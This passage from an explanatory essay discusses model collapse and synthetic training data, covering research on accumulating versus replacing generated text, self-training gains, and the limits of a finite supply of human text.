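and if that happens, the next model has no way to learn about it. Over many generations the losses add up, and the text becomes narrower.

In the same experiment, performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained a series of small language models on children's stories, adding each generation's output to the existing data. The loss stayed level or fell from one generation to the next, whereas it rose when the new output replaced the existing data.

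They proved a version of this for linear models. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten units. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the total, and the error it adds shrinks to 1/i² units:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65

The error stays below this limit no matter how many generations follow. Accumulation is also closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay available.

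This is a strong reply to the claim that synthetic text must ruin future models. It doesn't show that synthetic text makes them better, since the error remains even when it stops growing. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work in which a model trained on accumulated data ended up worse than one trained on the real data alone. The outcome depends on how much synthetic text developers add and how they choose it. None of these experiments included the selection and rewriting that developers now use.

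### Is generated text still human text?

A model can learn from text that a similar model wrote, even though that text contains no new facts about the world. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million parameters write text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, clearly better than the model that wrote the text. The extra computation had extracted patterns in the human text that one round of training had missed. This agrees with Finzi and colleagues' argument that what a learner can extract from data depends on its computation.

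Rewriting and self-teaching of this kind are still next-token prediction on text derived from human writing. The corpus presented in *It's All Training* (2026) is entirely synthetic, but it also derives from human text because it was seeded from sources such as Wikipedia. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat the same model trained on web pages by a wide margin. The models that write such a corpus also learned from human text, so their knowledge comes from the same finite supply.

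The finite supply of human text is less of a limit when something other than a person or a model can check whether generated text is right. A program can run generated code or check a generated proof, and each result is information that nobody had written down. Villalobos and colleagues note that synthetic data had worked best in such fields, including mathematics, programming and games. Training on the successful attempts can still use next-token prediction, as in the parity experiments. Because the supply of these attempts grows with computation, this training is much closer to Sutton's learning from experience than to imitation of the web.

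Training on a fixed body of human text can't keep benefiting from more computation indefinitely, and better training recipes only postpone the limit. But next-token prediction can learn from any kind of sequence, so the method itself can keep scaling as long as there are new sequences worth learning from. Computers can already produce these in mathematics and programming. For medicine, politics or the physical world, new information has to come from experiments, sensors and people, and these sources grow far more slowly than computing power.
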